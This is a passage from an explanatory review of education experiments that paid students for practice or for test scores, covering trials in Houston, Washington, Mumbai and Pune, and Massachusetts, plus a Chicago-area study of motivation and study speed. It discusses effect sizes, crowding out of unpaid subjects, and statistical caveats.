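Children in Houston's paying schools mastered 151 percent more objectives than those in the other schools, a gain of more than one standard deviation. Their gain on the state maths test was 0.076σ, about one-fourteenth of that. In Washington the two gains were much closer, at 0.168σ on an index of the paid measures and 0.138σ on an index of test scores. The researchers built the indices for the two cities differently, so the ratios aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast is too big to be explained by that alone.

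One reason for the small gain in Houston is that the software matched the test poorly. Of the software's 152 fifth-grade objectives, 105 matched any of the state's maths standards, and 91 of those 105 belonged to three of the test's six sections. Scores rose by 0.112σ (0.029) on these three sections and by a statistically insignificant 0.031σ (0.030) on the other three. But 0.112σ is still a small gain for so much practice, so the poor match can't be the whole explanation.

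Fryer and colleagues suggest that some children mastered the objectives by taking effort away from something equally useful, such as listening in class. This is the trade-off between mastery and attention in Hirshleifer's model. Another possibility is that the children mastered material they mostly knew already. A flat $2 per objective gives a child, or a helpful teacher, a reason to look for easy ones, which went down to second-grade level for the first four months. Fryer and colleagues don't say how many children did this.

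The paper also cites three earlier studies of the software, which had found no clear gain in maths from using it. The $2 therefore bought more use of a program that had never shown much effect on independent tests, so a larger response to the money could only multiply a small benefit.

The maths gain on the Stanford 10 was 0.026σ, which is smaller than the gain on the state test and about one standard error from zero. Issues in Science and Technology's *Do High-Stakes Tests Improve Learning?* argues that researchers should judge learning by low-stakes tests, because nobody has a reason to narrow their teaching to fit them. Little depended on the Stanford 10, while Texas fifth graders had to pass the state test to move up a grade, and Houston's teachers could earn bonuses for scores. Chance could account for the difference between the two maths estimates, but together they suggest that the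 average child learned very little extra maths.

### Losses in the subjects nobody paid for

In Houston, crowding out lowered scores in other subjects. The science and social studies estimates are more than two standard errors below zero, and the two reading estimates are slightly less certain. The average loss across the unpaid subjects was 0.059σ (0.019), about the same as the average gain of 0.053σ (0.021) across the two maths tests.

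The estimated loss on the state reading test depends on the analysis. With only earlier test scores as controls, the estimate was −0.061σ (0.026). Adding the students' background and the make-up of their schools reduced it to −0.039σ, which isn't statistically significant. In the older version, Fryer and colleagues put it at about −0.08σ. The science result hardly changes with the added controls, so it is better evidence of a loss than the reading result.

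Surveys suggest how the money might have drawn attention away from reading. Parents in the paying schools were 11.6 percentage points more likely than others to say they asked about maths class more often than reading class. Their children were 9.1 points more likely to prefer maths. This is unsurprising, since both parent and child earned $2 for each maths objective and nothing for a book.

Psychologists usually worry about a different kind of crowding out, in which payment reduces a child's interest in the work. Fryer and colleagues asked students how much they enjoyed schoolwork, and reported enjoyment didn't fall significantly in either city. It rose by 0.075σ (0.034) in Washington, while the Houston estimate was −0.077σ (0.065). Children seem to have moved their effort from one subject to another without coming to dislike schoolwork.

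### Strong students gained and weak students lost

The Houston averages combine very different results for children who began the year strong in maths and children who began it weak. The table compares the strongest and weakest fifths, ranked by their state maths scores before the trial. "Maths" averages the state test and the Stanford 10, and "other subjects" averages reading on both tests with science and social studies.

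| Effect in σ | Weakest fifth | Strongest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives mastered | 0.697 (0.048) | 1.751 (0.115) |
| Maths, end of the paid year | −0.021 (0.043) | 0.180 (0.061) |
| Other subjects, end of the paid year | −0.109 (0.048) | 0.031 (0.055) |
| Maths, two years later | −0.050 (0.056) | 0.336 (0.104) |
| Other subjects, two years later | −0.135 (0.059) | 0.056 (0.075) |

The weak students who were offered payment mastered many more objectives than weak students in the other schools, but they made no measurable gain in maths on either test and fell behind in every other subject. The strong students practised even more, improved in maths and did no worse in other subjects. Both patterns persisted two years after the last payment.

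The strong students' maths gain almost doubled after the payments stopped, whereas most programmes' effects fade. Only about 315 strong students had scores by then, and the standard error is large, so the true gain may not have grown at all. Paid students were also slightly more likely to be missing from the later state tests.

Fryer and colleagues explain the split with a model in which each student divides a fixed amount of effort between two subjects. A payment makes effort in maths more worthwhile. Under certain mathematical assumptions, which the trial didn't test, the student then takes effort away from reading, and the weaker the student is in maths, the more effort moves. A simpler version may be easier to believe. If an objective takes a strong child twenty minutes and a weak child an hour, the weak child gives up three times as much potential reading time to earn the same $2.

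The older version of the paper proposes that children learn something discouraging about themselves. A child who has never tried hard at maths doesn't know how good she could be. If payment gets her to try and her test score is still poor, she concludes that she has little ability and does less the following year. To support this, Fryer and colleagues looked only at paid students and compared their state test results with what their number of objectives would predict. A year later, students who had done worse than predicted scored 0.252σ (0.055) lower than those who had matched the prediction, while students who had done better scored 0.498σ (0.061) higher.

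This comparison isn't randomised, and a child who scores badly for the amount they practised may have a weaker teacher or more trouble at home, either of which would also lower next year's score. Fryer and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether children had lost faith in their own ability or in the usefulness of practice. Chicago's students gave up when their work didn't seem to bring results, which would fit either explanation.

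The older version also reports results one year after the payments ended, when the weak students were 0.223σ (0.056) behind in state maths and 0.170σ (0.080) behind in reading. By the second year the loss in state maths had shrunk to 0.042σ (0.064), so the damage to maths seems to have been temporary, while the loss in other subjects lasted.

The Houston results also differed by how schools organised their teaching, though this split gets much less attention. In schools with different teachers for maths and reading, the paid students lost 0.177σ (0.027) in the other subjects. In classes where one teacher taught everything, they gained 0.216σ (0.069) in those subjects and 0.294σ (0.077) in maths. Fryer and colleagues had expected the opposite, since a single teacher can easily move time from reading to maths. They conclude that teachers moving lesson time can't be the main cause of the losses.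 But schools chose how to organise their teaching, so the difference may reflect something else about those schools.

The split between strong and weak students also doesn't carry over to Washington, where the weakest fifth in maths gained 0.208σ (0.041) on the two state tests combined and the strongest fifth gained 0.079σ (0.047). That reversal is evidence against a general rule that payments help strong students and harm weak ones. It may matter that the Washington schools mostly paid for things that aren't specific to one subject, like homework and grades.

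### Substitutes and complements

Fryer and colleagues organise both trials around the price theory question of whether two things are substitutes, meaning one can replace the other, or complements, meaning each is worth more alongside the other.

Suppose a girl spends an hour on maths and an hour on reading every evening, and her school starts to pay for maths practice. If she and her parents care only about her total marks, she may drop reading and do two hours of maths. The subjects are then substitutes. But if her maths problems are long written stories, more maths practice does little good unless she also reads well, so the payment gives her a reason to keep reading, and the subjects are complements. Her effort and her father's can also be substitutes or complements. If he can explain what she would otherwise have worked out from the book, his effort replaces hers. If she practises only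 when he sits beside her, paying either of them gets both to work.

The choice of whom and what to pay follows from the answers:

| | Subjects are complements | Subjects are substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| **People are complements** | Pay one person for one subject | Pay one person for several subjects (Washington) |
| **People are substitutes** | Pay several people for one subject (Houston) | Pay several people for several subjects |

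Most earlier schemes paid one person for one thing, which makes sense only if all the inputs to learning are complements. The weak results of those schemes led Fryer and colleagues to doubt that they are. In Houston, maths scores rose while scores in other subjects fell, and they conclude that students treat subjects as substitutes, so a school should pay for several inputs at once. No one has yet tested the combination in the bottom right cell of the table.

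The trials don't test the theory that subjects are substitutes, although the Houston losses are what one would expect if they were, and the practical point is sensible. The researchers say that they combined payments only to make the incentive as strong as possible, and that their analysis plan included no test of substitutes or complements. The older paper fitted the same Houston data to the model about children discovering their ability. Because the newer theory came after the results and replaced an earlier one, it deserves less confidence than a theory that predicted them.

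The Washington scheme also doesn't quite match its place in the table. The model describes how students divide effort between maths and reading, whereas Washington's five measures were things like attendance, homework and uniform. Coming to class on time helps every subject, so there was no unpaid subject for the money to harm, at least in the schools that rewarded grades in every subject. Fryer and colleagues also had only maths and reading scores for Washington, so they couldn't have seen a loss in science like the one in Houston. A better experiment would pay some students in a city for maths practice and others for maths and reading practice, and test both groups in every subject.

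### Few schools, and two different cities

The Washington standard errors in the tables above were calculated as if about 9,000 test scores were independent, although the researchers assigned whole schools, and only thirty-four of them. When the researchers clustered the errors by school, which treats each school's students as a group, the errors were three or four times as large. At four times, the plausible range for the reading gain of 0.146σ would run from just below zero to about 0.31σ. With clustering, the first-year gains remained statistically significant, but the second-year and pooled gains fell just short of significance.

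As a further check, the researchers picked seventeen schools at random 50,000 times, treated them as the ones that had made the payments, and counted how often this produced gains as large as the real ones. On this test, the first-year test gains were significant and the pooled gains marginally so. When the researchers compared only school averages, the gains were no longer significant. Washington's programme probably raised scores, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the tables.

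In Houston, too, clustering made most of the average effects on test scores insignificant, but the difference between strong and weak students was more robust. When the researchers also corrected for the number of comparisons, the strong students' maths gain remained clearly significant. The weak students' loss in other subjects had a p-value of 0.111, meaning that chance would produce a result at least that large about one time in nine. Fryer and colleagues call this marginally significant, although the usual limit for that term is 0.10.

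These doubts also apply to their estimates of value for money. They put the annual return on the Washington programme at 32 percent, third among sixteen education programmes, and the return on Houston's at about 15 percent. The Houston figure includes only gains and losses in maths and reading, leaving out the lower scores in science and social studies.

Comparing the two cities raises the same difficulty as comparing Dallas with New York. Washington's students were older, their programme ran for twice as long, and they were paid every two weeks, while Houston's families waited three or four. The average Washington student also earned more than twice as much as the average Houston child. Houston also paid parents and teachers, so the trial can't show whose payments produced the results. If parents stopped asking about reading, for example, a scheme that paid only the children might have done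 less harm. Fryer and colleagues accept that differences between the cities may account for part of the difference in results, but argue that both schemes clearly changed what they paid for. That shows students in both cities responded to money, but not why scores in other subjects fell in Houston or whether the same payments would have had that effect in Washington.

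## Mumbai and Pune: the same lessons, paid two ways

Hirshleifer's trial in India tested both kinds of reward in the same lessons, whereas comparing Dallas with New York, or Washington with Houston, means comparing different children in different lessons. The trial took place in the 2014–15 school year in 45 maths classes in Mumbai and Pune, with children in grades four to six, most of them from poor families. Every class used the same software and took the same tests. Some classes earned rewards for practising, some for a test score, and the rest earned nothing.

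The teachers had applied to take part, and about 85 percent of the children had a teacher in the first or second year of the job. The average child was in a class of 39.

### Eight modules and two tests

The software was KA Lite, which puts Khan Academy's maths exercises and videos on cheap tablets that can work without a steady internet connection. Teachers gave it class time that would otherwise have gone to worksheets. The trial covered two units of the course, each about six weeks long. A unit had eight core modules (seven in one case), each on one topic, such as multiplying two-digit numbers.

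In each module, a child typed an answer and immediately learned whether it was right. After a wrong answer, the child could see the worked solution and had to enter the correct answer before going on. A child mastered the module by getting eight of the last ten questions right on the first attempt, and then did five more questions. The software drew every question at random from a large pool, so neighbours rarely saw the same numbers and copying was difficult.

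Each unit ended with two tests, which drew two questions from every module and gave no help or feedback along the way. Children took the second test two or three days after the first. The output classes earned rewards on the first test. Nobody earned rewards on the second, which Hirshleifer used to measure learning. It still counted as the unit's ordinary school test, so children had some reason to try.

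### Two prices and one maximum

Children earned points to spend in a shop on the tablet, where ten points were worth one rupee. In the input classes, each module question was worth 20 points and up to thirteen questions counted in each module, for a maximum of 2,080 points a unit. In the output classes, each correct answer on the first test earned 125 points, or 2,000 for a perfect score. Either way, a child could earn at most about 200 rupees a unit, a little over $3.

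A girl in an input class who mastered the multiplication module and got the last five questions right earned 260 points for that topic, and she watched her total rise as she worked. A girl in an output class who got both multiplication questions right on the test earned 250 points, but she earned nothing until then.

The points for mastery depended on a child's last ten answers, so a child could make up for an early mistake. A child who ran out of time kept whatever points those ten answers had earned. Hirshleifer didn't want to pay for questions attempted, because children might have typed in random numbers.

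The shop had 47 items, from an eraser for 1 rupee to a chess set for 155. Goods seemed better than cash because parents can take a child's money, and the schools didn't want cash in the classroom. Under both schemes the goods took two or three weeks to arrive, but children in the input classes could buy small things throughout the unit, while children in the output classes had nothing to spend until the end.

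Staff explained the rules to the classes and asked questions to check that the children understood. They also told every class, including the unpaid ones, that the worked answers were useful for learning. So these children had heard at least one way to do better, whereas Fryer's students in New York could think only of test-taking habits.

### Half the paid classes switched

Seventeen randomly chosen classes received no incentives in either unit. Of the other 28, seven earned points for modules in both units, seven earned them for the test in both units, and fourteen switched schemes after the first unit, half in each direction. Each unit therefore had fourteen input classes, fourteen output classes and seventeen without incentives. The paper's list of assignments shows that only half of the 28 switched, although J-PAL's summary gives the impression that all of them did.

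The switching was meant to show whether children rewarded for practising would keep practising when only test scores were rewarded. However, a class's first scheme could affect its score in the second unit, making the two schemes harder to compare. Hirshleifer had hoped to run more units, but principals could end the school year at a week or two's notice.

### Scores and practice

The table shows each scheme's effect relative to the unpaid classes, averaged over the two units, with standard errors in brackets. The last column is the p-value for the difference between the two schemes.

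| | Input classes | Output classes | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second test, which paid nobody | +0.577σ (0.172) | +0.242σ (0.170) | 0.015 |
| The same test, analysed as registered | +0.660σ (0.168) | +0.353σ (0.172) | 0.025 |
| First test, which paid the output classes | +0.515σ (0.174) | +0.369σ (0.169) | 0.206 |
| Work on the modules | +0.518σ (0.167) | +0.005σ (0.208) | 0.006 |
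| Core modules finished (3.3 in unpaid classes) | +1.1 (0.4) | +0.1 (0.5) | 0.014 |
| Questions needed to master a module | −0.393σ (0.063) | −0.120σ (0.072) | below 0.001 |
| Minutes on core modules (54 in unpaid classes) | +10.4 (9.1) | −0.7 (9.4) | 0.153 |

Input pay raised scores by 0.577σ, enough to move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 72nd. Output pay raised them by 0.242σ, which isn't statistically significant. The gap is 0.335σ. Standard methods can overstate certainty when a trial has only 45 classes, but a test designed for small numbers of groups gave a p-value of 0.021, so the gap is probably real. Its size is much less certain, since anything from under 0.1σ to about 0.6σ would fit the data.

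The claim that output pay failed is weaker than it looks. Before seeing any results, Hirshleifer registered a different analysis from the one she later made her main one. It measures how far each child's score moved from a baseline test taken before the trial. In that analysis, output pay raised scores by 0.353σ, which is significant under the usual test but narrowly misses significance (p = 0.054) under the check for small numbers of groups. She had a fair reason for her choice of main analysis, which also works for outcomes with no baseline, such as module practice. But someone who reads only that output pay had no significant effect, as in J-PAL's summary, won't know that the registered analysis is more favorable to it. The advantage of input pay over output pay is about 0.3σ in both analyses.

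The gains are large for a school programme. For comparison, Hirshleifer cites a trial in which cutting class sizes by a third raised scores by 0.19σ to 0.28σ. She points out that the Indian test covered exactly the topics the children had just practised, while most education policies affect scores less directly.

The average child earned 1,079 points a unit in the input classes and 864 in the output classes. Dividing these by the gains gives a price of about $0.32 for each 0.1σ under input pay and $0.60 under output pay, so input pay was nearly twice as cost-effective. The registered estimates would narrow the gap to roughly $0.28 against $0.41. These figures count only the rewards. A school that already has the tablets can use either scheme, but one without them could pay for test results immediately and would have to buy a way of checking practice before paying for it.

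Neither unit alone is enough to distinguish the two schemes. In the first unit, input pay raised scores by 0.368σ and output pay by 0.129σ (p = 0.216 for the difference). In the second, input pay raised them by 0.820σ and output pay by 0.351σ (p = 0.065). Both effects more than doubled, possibly because children and teachers were getting used to the software. The overall results are similar without the fourteen classes that switched, with gains of 0.614σ for input pay and 0.143σ for output pay.

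### Fewer questions, more mastery

In the table, work on the modules means the share of available module points that a child earned, or would have earned if their class had been paid for inputs. Input pay raised this share by about half a standard deviation. The estimated effect of output pay is almost exactly zero, but it is imprecise enough that a moderate rise or fall is possible. Children in the unpaid classes finished an average of 3.3 of the eight modules, and children in the input classes finished about one more.

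The extra module didn't take much extra time. The average child in an unpaid class spent only 54 minutes answering core module questions in a six-week unit. Input pay added about ten minutes, which could be chance. There was clearer evidence that children needed fewer questions to master a module, because they got more right first time. Only answers right at the first attempt earned points, so children had good reason to think before typing, or to study the worked answer to the last question. Classroom visitors had often seen children playing games on the tablet or using its camera when they were supposed to be practising.

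Among the third of children who spent more than 72 minutes on the modules, those in the input classes also mastered more per minute than the others. When Hirshleifer held time on the modules constant, using a method that relies on some untestable assumptions, the input gain fell only to 0.485σ. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from children concentrating harder during time the school had already set aside.

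Houston's children practised far more but gained little on the state test, while in India practice rose by half a standard deviation and test scores rose by about as much. An obvious reason is that the Indian test repeated the practice questions with different numbers, whereas much of Houston's test was unrelated to the software.

Children in the input classes, who earned nothing for the first test, did as well on it as children in the output classes, who earned points for it. It is less clear how the output classes raised their scores, since they did no more practice on the tablets. They may have listened more carefully to the teacher, studied in ways the tablets didn't record, or tried harder on the day of the test. Their gain was 0.369σ on the test that earned them points and 0.242σ on the one that didn't. Extra effort on the day would produce a gap like this, but the difference is too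 small to be sure.

### Measuring present bias

Hirshleifer measured present bias before the trial began, using real rewards. Children went through a list of choices between 12 rupees now and an amount in a week, which rose from 12 to 30 rupees in steps of three. They made the same choices between now and two weeks away, and between one week and two weeks away. A child who needs 21 rupees to wait from today until next week, but only 15 to wait from next week until the week after, counts as present-biased.

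One of the students then drew a numbered slip to decide which choice would count, so a child could lose something by answering carelessly. The schools insisted that children take their earnings as goods, such as crayons or notebooks. A child who doubts that next week's crayons will come looks impatient even if they aren't. To prevent this, teachers handed out the later rewards, and each child got a slip with the research manager's phone number. Many children called just to see whether it worked.

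About 17 percent of the children made inconsistent choices, such as switching back and forth down a list, and Hirshleifer treated their answers as missing. Of the remaining 1,216 children, 16 percent were present-biased, or about 190 across all 45 classes.

Input pay raised these children's scores by 0.275σ (0.122) more than other children's, for a total gain of about 0.82σ. Output pay raised their scores by only 0.056σ (0.117) more than other children's. Input pay also increased their module work by 0.274σ more, which fits the idea that they were putting off practice until someone paid them for it immediately. Fryer had wondered whether impatience might be the reason to pay for inputs, and this is better evidence for that than anything from the American cities.

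The evidence is still quite thin. The direct comparison between the extra benefit present-biased children got from input pay and the extra benefit they got from output pay has a p-value of 0.097. Hirshleifer had registered the analysis of different types of children as exploratory. But present bias wasn't just a stand-in for age, sex or earlier scores, since the effect of input pay didn't vary clearly with any of these.

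Present bias also can't explain most of the gap between the schemes. Among children who weren't present-biased, input pay beat output pay by about 0.31σ, compared with 0.34σ among all children. Only about one in eight test results came from children classed as present-biased, so their extra response adds roughly 0.03σ to the average gap.

The measure may have missed some impatience. It covered one or two weeks, in steps of 3 rupees, and sorted children into just two groups. It also tested willingness to wait for goods, and a child who would wait a week for crayons might still put off long multiplication.

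Under both schemes, the goods arrived two or three weeks after a child bought them, so neither gave an immediate reward to a child who cared only about having the crayons. Levitt, List and colleagues (2016), in *The Behavioralist Goes to School*, found that rewards for a test lost all their effect when students got them late. If rewarding inputs worked because the reward was immediate, the immediate part must have been the points or the pleasure of choosing something from the shop. Hirshleifer suggests both.

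### Did practice teach children that practice works?

In the American trials, the most plausible explanation seemed to be that students did not know how to raise their marks. If that were the main obstacle, paying them to practise for a few weeks might remove it. A child would see that practice raises her marks, and she would know what to do when the school later paid only for marks.

Hirshleifer used the switching classes to test this, comparing children who went from input pay to output pay with children who had output pay in both units. She estimated how much each scheme in the first unit still affected scores in the second. Input pay in the first unit added 0.353σ (0.166), and output pay added 0.293σ (0.197). The difference is small (p = 0.806), so there is no sign that being paid to practise taught children anything special about what produces marks.

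She offers two explanations. Children may have learned that practice works but still put it off once the immediate points stopped. Or they may never have noticed that it works, because they improved by concentrating harder, which is hard to see in oneself, and the whole class was improving at the same time. The second explanation would fit the college students who couldn't tell which of two study methods worked better.

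The test was weak, though. It depends on a few groups of seven classes, and with standard errors of nearly 0.2σ it could easily have missed a useful amount of learning. The results give some reassurance about harm, because whichever scheme a class had first seems to have helped its later scores. But the paid classes kept earning rewards in the second unit, so the trial can't show what happens when payment stops.

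### What the comparison leaves open

The input that worked in India was mastery, which is demanding and is also an intermediate output. The trial can therefore also fairly be described as comparing frequent payments for small results with a single payment for a larger one. This makes it poor evidence for paying children to attend or to hand in homework regardless of its quality, which Allan and Fryer suspected were the wrong things to pay for.

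The unpaid test also drew on the same question pools as the practice modules, so it is a good measure of whether children learned what they were asked to learn, but a weak one of their maths in general. Houston's losses showed up in science and social studies, which its scheme didn't pay for. The Indian trial had no test in any other subject, and its last test came within days of the end of the unit. Output pay might have spread children's effort more widely, or input pay might have pulled it away from other lessons, and the results would not show either.

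Input pay rewarded a different activity from output pay, and it also paid more often, showed a running total and let children buy small things early. Hirshleifer says further research would have to separate the effects of these differences. A school could, for example, pay for a short test every week, which would reward an output frequently. If that worked as well as paying for modules, input pay's advantage would come mostly from its timing.

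About a quarter of the children missed the unpaid test in any given unit. Teachers often gave groups of weaker children work from below their grade and tended not to give them the modules or the test. In the unpaid classes, children who took the test had starting scores about 0.4σ higher than those who missed it. The share of children who missed it was similar in all three groups, and a check on starting scores found no sign that the absences biased the comparison (p-value 0.8). Module work, which covers nearly everyone, rose by about the same amount, 0.543σ, when the missing children were included.

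But the result applies mainly to children whose teachers thought they could manage the grade's work. This matters because Houston's weakest students gained no maths and lost ground in other subjects. In India, children who started in the bottom half gained as much from input pay as those in the top half, but many of the very weakest, who might have done worse, never took the test.

Part of input pay's advantage may also reflect a low price for test marks. Hirshleifer assumed a straight-line relationship, in which a child who got 60 percent of the module questions right would get 60 percent of the test right. If more practice actually added fewer marks than that, output pay was the weaker incentive even though the maximum was the same. Children do respond to price, as Houston's temporary increases showed, and no class in India earned 250 points for a test question. Input pay was better value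 at the prices Hirshleifer tried, but a school could not conclude that it would be better value at every price.

The study has also been slow to reach a journal. Hirshleifer circulated it as a working paper in 2017, and it was still one in October 2021.

### Health workers, and a trial that hasn't reported

*Different Strokes for Different Folks?* (Mohanan, Donato and colleagues, 2021) made a similar comparison with adults, in maternity care in India. Some providers earned money for meeting standards of care (inputs) and others for their patients' results. According to Hirshleifer, the two contracts were equally effective, but the input contract was much more cost-effective. So input pay was more cost-effective in both studies, but they differ on whether it gets better results.

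3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, reported a result closer to the classroom one. According to its *Improving maternal and child health programmes in India*, input contracts cut the rate of heavy bleeding after birth by 28 percent, while output contracts had no such effect. The journal article deserves more weight because it is the later and fuller analysis, but the difference between the two accounts shows how sensitive these comparisons can be.

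Health workers could well do better than children under output pay. Mohanan and colleagues start from the idea that people with different skills respond differently to the two contracts, because someone paid for results can gain by trying a new method but also bears the risk that it fails. A skilled midwife, like Prendergast's manager in Armenia, may well know a better way to do the job than following a checklist, while a ten-year-old learning long multiplication probably doesn't.

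Researchers have planned at least one more direct comparison with students, in the United States. J-PAL's *Incentives and Coaching for Student Achievement* describes a pilot with an online test-preparation company that would compare pay for effort with pay for test scores. It would also offer some students a coach to give them feedback and a personal study plan. The coaching is the most interesting part, because it could separate two of Fryer's explanations. If students paid for scores did much better with a coach, that would suggest they hadn't known how to study. If coaching made no difference and pay for effort still won, self-control would look like the bigger problem. The project belongs to a November 2015 funding round, but in June 2026 J-PAL's page still described the experiment in the future tense, and no results seem to have appeared.

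## Summer reading and online maths: which students respond

In India, paying children to practise helped the present-biased ones most. Two American trials looked at other differences between students. One offered prizes for summer reading and compared children who liked reading with those who didn't. The other paid students for maths exercises and recorded how long each exercise took, so researchers could tell unwilling students from slow ones.

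### Books by post, with and without prizes

*Motivation and Incentives in Education* (Guryan, Kim and Park, 2015) reports a trial from the summer of 2008 with 415 children at nine elementary schools in a Massachusetts city. Most of them were about to start fourth or fifth grade. The researchers randomly split the children in each classroom into three equal groups. The first group got ten books by post, one a week. The second got ten books this way too, and could earn prizes for reading them. The third got its books in the autumn, after everyone had taken a reading test.

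Each book came with a postcard asking for the title, the child's favourite part, and which reading strategies from the spring lessons the child had used. In the prize group, each completed postcard earned 5 points, worth about $5, so a child who read all ten books could get a scooter or a toy robot. The prize catalogue came with every book, but children couldn't order anything until the end of the summer. The researchers announced the prizes only after the children had chosen their books, so nobody could pick short ones to earn more.

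The payment was more than twice the one in Dallas, but the check was looser, since a child could probably fill in the postcard after a few chapters. The researchers measured reading by asking every child in the autumn to list the titles they had read, rather than by using the postcards. This also gave them a count for unpaid children, which the Dallas trial lacked.

| Average per child | Books in autumn | Books by post | Books by post, with prizes |
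|---|---|---|---|
| Books read from the child's own ten | 0.4 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| All books read over the summer | 4.3 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Autumn comprehension score | 0.044σ | −0.027σ | −0.015σ |

The prizes led children to read about 1.3 more of the books they had been sent (standard error 0.47), but only 0.8 more books in total (0.45), because they read some of these books in place of others. Guryan and colleagues estimate that this substitution was about half of the effect, though their figures imply a third. Of the 151 children who could earn prizes, 100 earned some points and 75 claimed a prize.

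Comprehension didn't improve. The prize group scored 0.012σ (0.064) higher than the group that got only books, and neither group did better than the children who were still waiting for their books. That isn't surprising, since less than one extra book is very little reading. The trial is better evidence about who responds to a reward than about whether reading improves comprehension.

### Keen readers and reluctant readers

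If a reward works by making up for impatience or short-sightedness, it should mainly change the behaviour of children who wouldn't read much without it. To test this, the researchers gave every child a 27-item questionnaire on reading motivation before the summer began.

The evidence that more motivated children responded more to the incentives is weaker than it sounds in the abstract. For a child one standard deviation keener on reading, the effect of books plus prizes, compared with no books, was larger by 1.30 mailed books read (0.48). The effect of books without prizes was also larger, by 0.91 (0.39). The difference, which is the prizes' contribution, is 0.39 (0.58), and chance could easily explain it. For all books read, the difference is slightly negative, at −0.19 (0.60).

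The mailed books suited keen readers, but it is unclear whether the prizes did. The trial gave no sign that prizes worked better on reluctant readers, although the standard errors are too large to rule it out. The prizes also came at the end of the summer, which is late for an impatient child. A weekly prize might have reached different children.

The pattern is stronger in one part of the sample because of a mistake in the design. The researchers meant to match books to each child's reading level using the Lexile scale, which scores readers and books on the same range. Each child chose 14 books at a school book fair, and the researchers sent the ten closest to the child's score. But the fair's 115 books covered too narrow a range of difficulty. Nearly nine in ten of the weakest readers got books that were hard for them, and a similar share of the best readers got books that were easy. Only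 the middle third mostly got books at their level.

Among children with well-matched books, the prizes raised the total number of books read by 1.7 (0.9). They added 0.9 (0.8) for children whose books were too hard and nothing for those whose books were too easy. Within the well-matched group, the prizes' effect on the number of mailed books read was larger by about two books for each standard deviation of motivation. This difference is significant according to the paper's text, but it isn't marked as significant in the table, where its standard error appears to be copied from another group's.

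In the same group, the effect of the prizes on comprehension rose with motivation, by 0.27σ (0.11) per standard deviation of motivation in the autumn and 0.38σ (0.16) on the state test the next spring. Guryan and colleagues see this as a sign that rewards can help keen readers who have suitable books. However, the average effect was about zero (−0.04σ). If keen readers gained, reluctant readers must have lost about as much, and the paper doesn't discuss that.

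These results depend on about 140 children divided among three groups and on an unplanned mismatch. The paper also makes dozens of comparisons of this kind, so some would look significant by chance. The researchers rightly ask readers to treat the results with caution.

They suggest that keen readers want to read properly anyway, so they don't do just the minimum needed for the prize, while reluctant readers may get through a book without learning much from it. A World Bank blog post on the version published in 2016 gives two more of their interpretations. Motivated children tend to be better readers already, so rewards could widen the gap between strong and weak readers. Alternatively, less motivated children may have needed more help than just books sent by post. In that case, rewards might work on reluctant readers if someone also helps them to read.

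### When more reading raises comprehension

A trial of this size provides little evidence on whether reading more books improves comprehension at all. Guryan, Kim and Quinn (2014), in *Does Reading During the Summer Build Reading Skills?*, tested the same programme in 463 classrooms of second and third graders, again posting ten books to each child. The children read more over the summer. Comprehension rose significantly among third-grade girls, but not among third-grade boys or second graders of either sex.

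The researchers then examined the link between reading and comprehension by comparing classrooms. They had randomised children within each classroom, so every classroom was a small experiment. Comprehension rose most in the classrooms where the books increased reading most, as we would expect if extra reading builds skill. This pattern was stronger for girls and when children had read carefully enough to answer basic questions about the books.

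This comparison is weaker evidence than a simple randomised one, because whatever made the books popular in one classroom, such as an enthusiastic teacher, may also have made them more useful there. But an earlier trial of the programme, described by Guryan and colleagues, suggests the same conclusion. Gains in that trial were largest when the postcards encouraged children to read aloud to their parents and use the strategies from their lessons.

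How much a child gains from an extra book therefore seems to depend on how the child reads it, which a count of books doesn't measure. The quiz in Dallas was a better check than the postcard because it rewarded children only for reading with some care. But a book that is far too hard for a child won't be useful even with a quiz.

### Unwilling or slow

The reading trial measured how much children liked reading, but not how much they gained from an hour of it. School records have a similar gap. A boy who rarely finishes his maths homework may dislike the work, or it may take him so long that the grade isn't worth the time. His marks look the same either way, but a reward suits the first problem better than the second.

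*Disentangling Motivation and Study Productivity as Drivers of Adolescent Human Capital Formation* (Cotton, Hickman and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment designed to separate motivation, meaning how willing a student is to give up time for maths, from study productivity, meaning how quickly the student turns time into finished work. The figures below come from the January 2025 revision. The final article, *Why Don’t Struggling Students Do Their Homework?* (Cotton, Hickman and colleagues, 2026), keeps the main conclusions.

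The experiment took place in the 2013–14 school year with 1,676 fifth and sixth graders in three school districts around Chicago, one rich, one close to the state average and one poor. For ten days, the students could use a website with 80 maths tasks, on top of their normal homework. Each task had six multiple-choice problems, and students completed it by getting at least five right. They could try again as often as they liked, but the site shuffled the questions and answers each time to discourage guessing. It also recorded the time of every page view.

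The researchers randomly gave each student one of three offers, each of which paid a fixed sum plus an amount per task. A student had to finish at least two tasks to be paid anything.

| Fixed sum | Price per task | Pay for 12 tasks | Pay for 20 tasks | Pay for 80 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $0.75 | $24 | $30 | $75 |
| $10 | $1.00 | $22 | $30 | $90 |
| $5 | $1.25 | $20 | $30 | $105 |

Cotton and colleagues call this pay for output, to contrast it with pay for hours. In the usual terms of the student trials it is pay for an input, and a finished task is much like a mastered module in Hirshleifer's trial. Cotton and colleagues had no unpaid group because they wanted to learn how students respond to a change in pay, not whether paying them is better than not paying them.

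### How random pay separates the two

In a simplified version of their model, which leaves out the random variation in how long a task takes, a student keeps working until

p/k = m·c′(T)

Here p is the price per task and k is the hours the student needs for one, so p/k is an hourly wage. T is the time the student has already spent. The right-hand side is the burden of working a little longer. In it, c′(T) has the same shape for everyone and rises as the student gets tired or has to give up better things. Less willing students have a larger m.

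Suppose one girl needs 5 minutes for a task, another needs 20, and both can earn $1 a task. The first girl earns $12 an hour and the second $3. If they are equally willing to work, the second will stop sooner, and her teacher may well mistake this for laziness. If both finish twelve tasks, the second girl has worked four hours for what the first earned in one, so she is far more willing to work.

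The website's clock provides k for each student who finishes a few tasks, but not m, because nobody knows in advance how fast the burden of work rises with time. Randomly assigned pay helps estimate m. The three groups contain the same mix of willing and unwilling, fast and slow students, so the middle student in the $0.75 group would, on average, also have been the middle student in the $1.00 group. The difference in how many tasks those two finish is the response to the higher pay. In ordinary school life, rewards for work vary with parents, teachers and ability, so a similar comparison would mix the effect of the reward with differences between the students who get it.

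Raising the payment from $0.75 to $1.00 added about 5.8 tasks per student on average, and a further rise to $1.25 added 3.8. The smaller second increase shows that students become more reluctant to give extra time as they give more of it. Once Cotton and colleagues had estimated how this reluctance grows, they could infer each student's m from their speed, pay and hours.

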